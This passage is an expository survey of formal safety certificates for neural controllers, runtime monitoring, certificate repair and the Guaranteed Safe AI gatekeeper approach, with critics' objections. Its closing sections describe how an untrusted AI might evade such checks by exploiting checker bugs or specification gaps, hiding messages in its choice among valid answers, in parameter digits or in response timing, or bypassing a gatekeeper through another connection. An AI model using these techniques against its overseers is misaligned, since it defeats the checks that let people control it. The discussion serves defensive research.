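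An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition has failed, but it does not predict an accident. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence about states that the machine has not visited. Someone must also decide beforehand what the machine will do when an alarm goes off. Cao and colleagues tested monitors with a predefined intervention on a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The combination reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the monitors took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

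### Retraining on what a monitor finds

The states that a monitor flags can also serve as training data. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use them to repair a policy and its certificate when engineers can run and observe the system but have no equations for its dynamics.

The simplest monitor would record collisions, but only after they happened. Yu and colleagues also monitor the certificate. Their first monitor flags a state if it is unsafe or if one of the certificate's conditions fails there. Because the system runs in continuous time, the monitor uses two successive observations to estimate how fast the certificate's value is changing. Their second monitor uses a limit on the machine's acceleration to estimate how soon the machine could reach an unsafe state or violate one of the conditions, and flags the current state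 if that time is too short. The learner then retrains the networks with the flagged states.

They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The table gives the share of flight time when each statement was true, averaged over 50 new runs.

| Training | Drone was safe | Certificate's condition on its rate of change held |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 93.99% | 45.38% |
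| Retrained on collisions only | 96.61% | – |
| Retrained with the first monitor | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Retrained with the second monitor, best setting | 99.09% | 91.67% |

Monitoring the certificate removed most of the unsafe flight time that remained after retraining on collisions alone. The repaired certificate still does not prove that the policy is safe, because its condition failed for more than 8 per cent of the flight time. Yu and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee anything about the repaired policy, which could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

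In a second test, a ship had to steer among 32 others. Its policy was already almost always safe, but the certificate was poor. Retraining only the certificate reduced the number of violations without changing how the ship steers.

### Which inequality to check again

When the machine or its task changes, the definition of a barrier certificate shows what engineers have to prove again.

| What changes | What to check again |
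|---|---|
| The policy | The one-step condition |
| The dynamics | The one-step condition |
| New unsafe states appear | The separation condition, at the new unsafe states |
| The machine may start from new states | The starting condition, at the new starting states |

New unsafe states don't affect the one-step condition, because it applies only at states that are not unsafe, and there are now fewer of those.

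Suppose engineers retrain the vehicle's policy to steer more gently, and u = −0.7x becomes u = −0.3x. The closed loop changes from 0.5x to 0.9x. The certificate |x| − 0.8 with λ = 0.5 now requires

0.9|x| − 0.8 ≤ 0.5|x| − 0.4,

which is true whenever |x| ≤ 1. The old certificate is therefore still valid throughout the lane, although the margin has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.08 at an offset of 0.8 and vanishes at the edge of the lane. A policy that was safe with a gust of 0.4 may no longer be.

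If the new policy is u = −0.1x, each step takes the vehicle from x to 1.1x. It moves from 0.8, where the certificate's value is 0, to 0.88, where the value is 0.08, so the condition fails for every λ. No other certificate would help, because a vehicle that starts at 0.5 leaves the lane after eight steps.

After retraining a policy, engineers can use the new file to check the one-step condition everywhere, without knowing where the new policy differs from the old one. If they can prove that the two policies agree outside some region, they only have to check inside it. Ordinary training rarely allows this, since adjusting a network's weights usually changes its output almost everywhere.

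### When the dynamics change in one place

A change in the dynamics is harder to handle, because engineers may know where it happened without knowing how the machine will now behave there. For example, a robot's operator might know that water has spilled in one room but not how slippery the floor has become. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows, without new training, how much of a probabilistic guarantee survives such a change.

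Their method starts from a reach-avoid supermartingale that proves a probability ρ of reaching the target safely. Let c be the certificate's lowest value in the region where the dynamics have changed. The new guarantee is

the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/c,

provided that c is at least 1. If c is below 1, no guarantee survives.

The formula treats the changed region as unsafe. The certificate's value is at most 1 at the start, so by the maximal inequality the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. The machine therefore reaches the target without entering the changed region with probability at least 1 − 1/c, whatever happens inside that region.

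The certificate 4x² proved that the vehicle in gusty wind had a 75 per cent probability of reaching the middle of the lane. If ice forms at every offset of 0.8 or more, the certificate's lowest value on the ice is 2.56, so the guarantee drops to 61 per cent. If the ice begins at 0.6, the guarantee drops to 31 per cent. If it begins at 0.4, the lowest value is 0.64 and the certificate correctly gives no guarantee, because some vehicles now start on the ice.

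Lutz and colleagues also prove that this is the best guarantee the old certificate can give for every possible change in the region. For example, the ice might stop the vehicle, and then the certificate's value would not fall there.

The method was tested on a robot in a nine-room warehouse, where a separate policy handles each move from one room to the next. After an unknown change in room 2, the guarantee for the move from room 4 to room 5 fell from 0.88 to 0.70, even though room 2 is not on that route. The robot's original path across the warehouse went through room 2 and lost its guarantee completely. A standard shortest-path program then found another path, through rooms 3, 4 and 7. Its four moves had guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, with a product of about 0.34.

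Across changes in seven rooms, VeRecycle gave an average guarantee of 0.38 for the whole trip. Refining the old certificates by further training gave 0.42, and training new ones from scratch gave 0.20. Complete recertification took about 15 minutes on average for a single move, roughly a thousand times as long as VeRecycle. VeRecycle does worst when a certificate has needlessly low values in places the robot never has to visit, because a change there lowers the guarantee more than it should.

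The guarantee depends on drawing the region large enough. The formula allows for any behaviour inside the region but is valid only if nothing has changed outside it, so a thin film of water that has spread under the door and beyond the region would make the guarantee false.

### A new obstacle

A new obstacle adds unsafe states but doesn't change the dynamics. Suppose a strip of broken road surface appears along the lane. If it covers offsets from 0.85 to 0.95, the certificate |x| − 0.8 is already positive there, and the old proof still holds. If it covers offsets from 0.6 to 0.7, the certificate is negative there, so the separation condition fails. The policy u = −0.7x is still safe, because a vehicle that starts within 0.5 metres of the centre only gets closer. Changing the 0.8 in the network's output layer to 0.55 gives a certificate that proves this. If the strip covers offsets from 0.2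 to 0.3, the policy would take the vehicle from 0.5 to 0.25, so no certificate can prove the policy safe and the policy itself has to change.

Lv and colleagues automate this kind of repair. They draw a box around the obstacle, with a margin, and keep the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, the program tries three stages in order.

1. It keeps the policy and changes only the last layer of a certificate that it has already learned. The conditions are then linear in the unknown weights, so a linear program can find suitable ones or show that none exist within the chosen limits.
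2. If that fails, it adjusts the policy too, and uses the amount by which the linear conditions fail as the training loss.
3. If that also fails, it trains a new policy and a new certificate for the box alone.

The one-step condition must also hold when the machine crosses into or out of the box, where one certificate gives the value before the step and the other gives the value after it. Otherwise, the machine could pass from a state that one certificate counts as safe to a state that the other does not. The program computes which states the machine can cross from and to, and checks the condition for those crossings.

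Lv and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks, adding five obstacles to each, and it succeeded every time. They report that it was 17.3 times as fast as full retraining on average, but this average covers only three cases, because full retraining succeeded within two hours only for the first obstacle on three of the tasks. In those cases, the repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast. More importantly, the repair kept working where full retraining failed. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the original policies.

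Most later repairs needed only the first stage and took 11 to 90 seconds. The repair for the first obstacle was sometimes much slower, and for the pendulum it required all three stages and took more than 15 minutes. Until a repair is complete, the machine has no valid certificate for the new obstacle, so it has to wait somewhere safe or rely on a fallback.

The size of the box also affects repair. On two of the tasks, a box 40 per cent smaller than the default made repair impossible, and one 40 per cent larger made local retraining necessary. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box about twice the size of the obstacle.

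On one task with three obstacles and 200 runs, the repair took 96 seconds in total, while a shield that corrects the policy's actions near obstacles took 573 seconds for its repeated checks and corrections. A repair is worthwhile only if the machine meets the same obstacle many times, so a shield is better suited to obstacles that soon go away.

This method requires engineers to know where the obstacle is and how the machine moves around it. Cameras or other sensors supply the location, and the proof depends on that location being exact. Lv and colleagues do not account for sensing or model errors in their method, but they note that engineers can allow for known error bounds by enlarging the unsafe set or increasing the margins.

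### Adding vehicles to a platoon

Sometimes a deployed system changes by getting bigger. In a platoon, each vehicle follows the one in front, and a small change of speed at the head can grow into a stop-and-go wave further back. A platoon is string stable if disturbances don't grow as they pass along it. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves this property with a separate Lyapunov network for each vehicle and shows when engineers can reuse those networks.

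Each vehicle's one-step condition limits its next value to a weighted sum of its own current value and those of the vehicles that influence it, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. The weights must add up to less than 1. Suppose they are 0.6 for the vehicle itself and 0.3 for the one in front. If no vehicle's value is above 10 now and there is no outside disturbance, none can be above 9 after the next step, regardless of the number of vehicles.

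If the vehicles respond only to those ahead, adding some at the back can't affect the ones already verified, so the checker only has to examine the new ones. Removing vehicles from the back requires no new check. More generally, a certificate also holds for any vehicle with the same dynamics, policy and pattern of neighbours as one already verified.

Zhou and colleagues allow for some variation between vehicles. If the next state depends linearly on a set of parameters and the Lyapunov functions are convex, checking the extreme parameter values covers all the values between them. In the lane example, with u = −0.7x and the Lyapunov function |x|, a drift coefficient of 1 gives the closed loop 0.3x and a coefficient of 1.6 gives 0.9x. In both cases |x| shrinks to at most 0.9 times its previous value, so it does for every coefficient from 1 to 1.6.

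Here, engineers must know which vehicles influence which others. If a vehicle near the front also reacts to the one behind it, vehicles that join at the back can affect those the checker has already verified, and the shortcut no longer applies.

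## Using separate certificates for more capable AI

The neural policies in the experiments so far were small networks with narrow tasks. Some researchers want to use the same approach, an untrusted search followed by a trusted check, for much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, which outsiders can audit, that the AI meets the specification in that model.

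The world model is a dynamics model that covers whatever the specification mentions, such as other drivers or a patient's body. The evidence may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Testing alone doesn't qualify, because testers can miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

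A powerful AI can do the hard work of finding the proof. The program that checks the proof may need only a few hundred lines. People have to understand that program, but not the AI or the proof. As with a certificate network, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was trained.

Dalrymple and colleagues also keep the world model separate from the policy. The alternative is to turn the policy itself into something people can read and prove theorems about. They expect this to be harder in many cases, but they treat it as an empirical question. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

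Doubt about the world model weakens a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over 10,000. So when the model has some chance of being wrong at each step, even a certificate that proves safety for unlimited time in the model supports only a short-term claim about the real machine.

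### From a gatekeeper to a set of tools

ARIA backed Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million to develop this approach. His 2024 plan centred on a gatekeeper, a safeguard that lets an AI operate only within limits covered by a formal proof. The most capable general-purpose models would help experts write the world model and specification, and would search for proofs. Further training would turn one such model into a policy that is easy to verify. Dalrymple listed barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales among the useful proofs. A backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees would take over whenever verification of the main policy failed.

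The programme was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple's larger, political aim was for governments and companies to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees. He hoped they might agree to this if he could show that such AI could protect the world from rogue AI within 15 years, while earning more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI could earn.

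By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the May 2026 thesis that £18 million intended for machine learning has gone to tools for writing models and specifications and for producing and checking proofs.

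She also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme set a precedent. In that programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose control links now often run over the internet.

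Neural certificates remain part of the plan. Proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, so Ammann wants AI to search for a certificate, which is much easier to check than to find. The tools would store certificates alongside their world models and use any counterexamples in the next search. She says "the checker stays small and trusted", but for neural policies this is still an aim. Current checkers are large programs with a history of bugs, and they can take hours to check even a small certificate network in six dimensions.

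If the checker is reliable, the main things left to trust are the specification and the world model, so another part of the programme studies how people can audit them. A further part covers how institutions can govern these tools, including Ammann's demand that outsiders be able to tell whether a proof concerns the system in question.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics provides an impressive example of untrusted search with a trusted check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis states that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof consists of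 about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's short statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
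- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

They ran the proof checkers on a plain data file exported from the code, so malicious instructions hidden in the code could not interfere.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists that file at 61.6 gigabytes. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check it, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Nobody had to trust Claude or follow its reasoning to check the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft guide to the argument was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

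Bugs in the checkers also matter more with such proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that a spate of them turned up in Lean's checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to, but he created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Checkers for neural policies do not yet have a comparable proof.

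A proof can be correct but prove a different statement from the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results.

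In mathematics, a program can detect this mismatch because the intended theorem and the theorem the code proves can both be formal statements, whereas no program can compare the equation 1.2x + u with a real road. A theorem also doesn't have to match a deployed object that has sensors, weights that might change after the check, and physical dynamics that a model could get wrong. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can search for enormous proofs without being trusted, but it doesn't show whether anyone can write an adequate world model.

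Software falls in between. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original for any input under about a gigabyte. The theorem is about the program itself, so it needs no model of the physical world, although the compiler and the chip still have to work. The specification still needs thought, because a program that left its input unchanged, and so compressed nothing, would satisfy the same theorem.

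### Modelling the world

Critics doubt that this success can extend to physical systems. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) collects their objections and responds to them. One critic writes that any guarantees "will at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The critic gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified its software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Critics also expect AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications, and the Riemann proof gives no reason to disagree.

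Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still sound, provided it allows for everything that could happen. The lane proof does this by covering every gust of up to 0.4 metres without predicting any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly, by listing the ways they might behave and requiring safety in every case.

This kind of caution has drawbacks. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann would test each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. This is much easier than simulating a whole body, but she accepts that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. A model that allows for too many possibilities also makes a proof impossible. For instance, if gusts can reach 0.6 metres, no certificate exists for the policy u = −0.7x.

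Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original paper, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That seems too strong for well-understood machines, since engineers have good bounds on how cars brake and aircraft turn. The objection is more convincing for open-ended settings. When a commenter asked Ammann for a sound model of human psychology, another commenter could only suggest limiting how many bits of information people receive from the AI.

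Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a machine at run time would be pointless if its guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can reveal when the model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is not convincing, because an agent can correct its plan as it goes, and making one plan work takes less knowledge than bounding the effects of every possible action. They argue more convincingly that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that specifying a world model at least makes them explicit.

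### Defining harm

The specification raises a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could instead measure something that usually accompanies harm, but a capable AI might find a way to satisfy the measure and still do harm.

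Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots. She recommends it for fields such as electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can list the states to avoid without defining harm in general. Omohundro, who co-wrote the original paper, gives the example of machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would still have to judge which sequences are harmful and list the permitted ones, but the proof would only have to show that the machine can make nothing else.

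Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that they are important. The complaint is fair, since a verified grid controller does not make a chatbot safer. Ammann answers that secure infrastructure limits the damage that a rogue AI, or a person misusing one, could do. Hatfield-Dodds also calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Verified software partly answers this, but the May 2026 thesis still describes demonstrations for power grids and similar systems as a goal.

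The objections about world models and harm apply to any formal guarantee about an AI's effects. Combining the policy and the certificate in one network would not remove the need for a world model or a specification of harm.

### Networks too large to check

Ammann quotes Hatfield-Dodds as saying that "model weights are just completely intractable to reason about", and she largely agrees. A separate certificate network does not solve this problem, because the one-step condition still contains the policy. The largest policies in the earlier experiments with both networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, while a large language model has billions of weights.

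One published reply is to let the large model design a small controller. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could write ordinary code that a checker can verify, or that researchers could extract such code from what a network has learned. In the lane example, a language model could propose the rule u = −0.7x and the certificate |x| − 0.8. The checker would then examine two short formulas, and the language model would not have to run on the vehicle. However, a small controller may perform worse than a large one.

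Omohundro would instead check the large model's outputs. The model can compute in any way, but it must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper checks the proof and only then lets the solution take effect. This avoids analyzing the network, but every output must be checked, and a moving car needs a safe fallback if no proof arrives in time. It also works only for tasks with a formal specification. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would cover, and the idea's practical importance depends largely on the answer.

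The network's size therefore makes it harder to prove things about the network itself. One way around this is to separate the AI that proposes a solution from the program that checks it.

### Agents without a compact state

A certificate also needs a state as its input. The vehicle's state is one number and the satellite's is six. A few numbers can't describe the state of an agent built on a language model, which might read web pages, run programs and send messages. Its state includes the text it has read. If that text is 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and each token has 100,000 possible values, there are 10^500,000 possible texts. Similar texts can also have opposite effects, since adding "not" can reverse an instruction. A checker therefore can't test a few texts and rely on a Lipschitz constant to cover the others. The state also includes the websites and people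 the agent deals with, and no one has equations for them.

Some specifications need only a small part of this state. For example, if an agent must never change files outside one folder, the state can be the list of files that have changed. The proof then holds whatever the agent requests, because a small program called a safety filter refuses every forbidden request. The proof therefore does not depend on the size of the language model. But the guarantee covers only what the small state describes. An agent that keeps to its folder can still write dangerous instructions in a file there, and a person may follow them.

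This difficulty comes from having to describe the agent and its surroundings as a system with a manageable state. Reachability analysis has the same difficulty, even though it uses no certificate.

### Risks that come from the separation

An untrusted AI that writes both a solution and its proof may look for a gap in the specification or a bug in the checker. Dalrymple argues in the ARIA interview that a trusted proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The checker still can't detect that the specification is too weak.

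An untrusted AI could also hide information in a solution that passes the check. If 1,024 different answers are acceptable, the AI can convey ten bits of information through which one it picks. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If this is too strict, the gatekeeper could instead limit how much choice the AI has. A commenter adds that the AI's response time could carry a message.

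Requiring that only one policy pass verification is rarely realistic. In the lane example, even with gusts of up to 0.4 metres, the certificate |x| − 0.8 with λ = 0.5 is valid for every rule u = −kx with k between 0.7 and 1.7. An AI could therefore encode a long message in the decimal places of k. The vehicle would still be safe, because the proof covers its motion whatever the digits mean. The danger is that someone or something else might read the message and act on it, which the lane specification does not cover.

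The critics also ask how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. This problem affects any proof prepared in advance, with or without a certificate network. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. A gatekeeper that checks outputs avoids part of the problem, because it can release the exact output it has just checked. But it must control every route by which the AI can affect the world, since a second connection to the motors would bypass the check.
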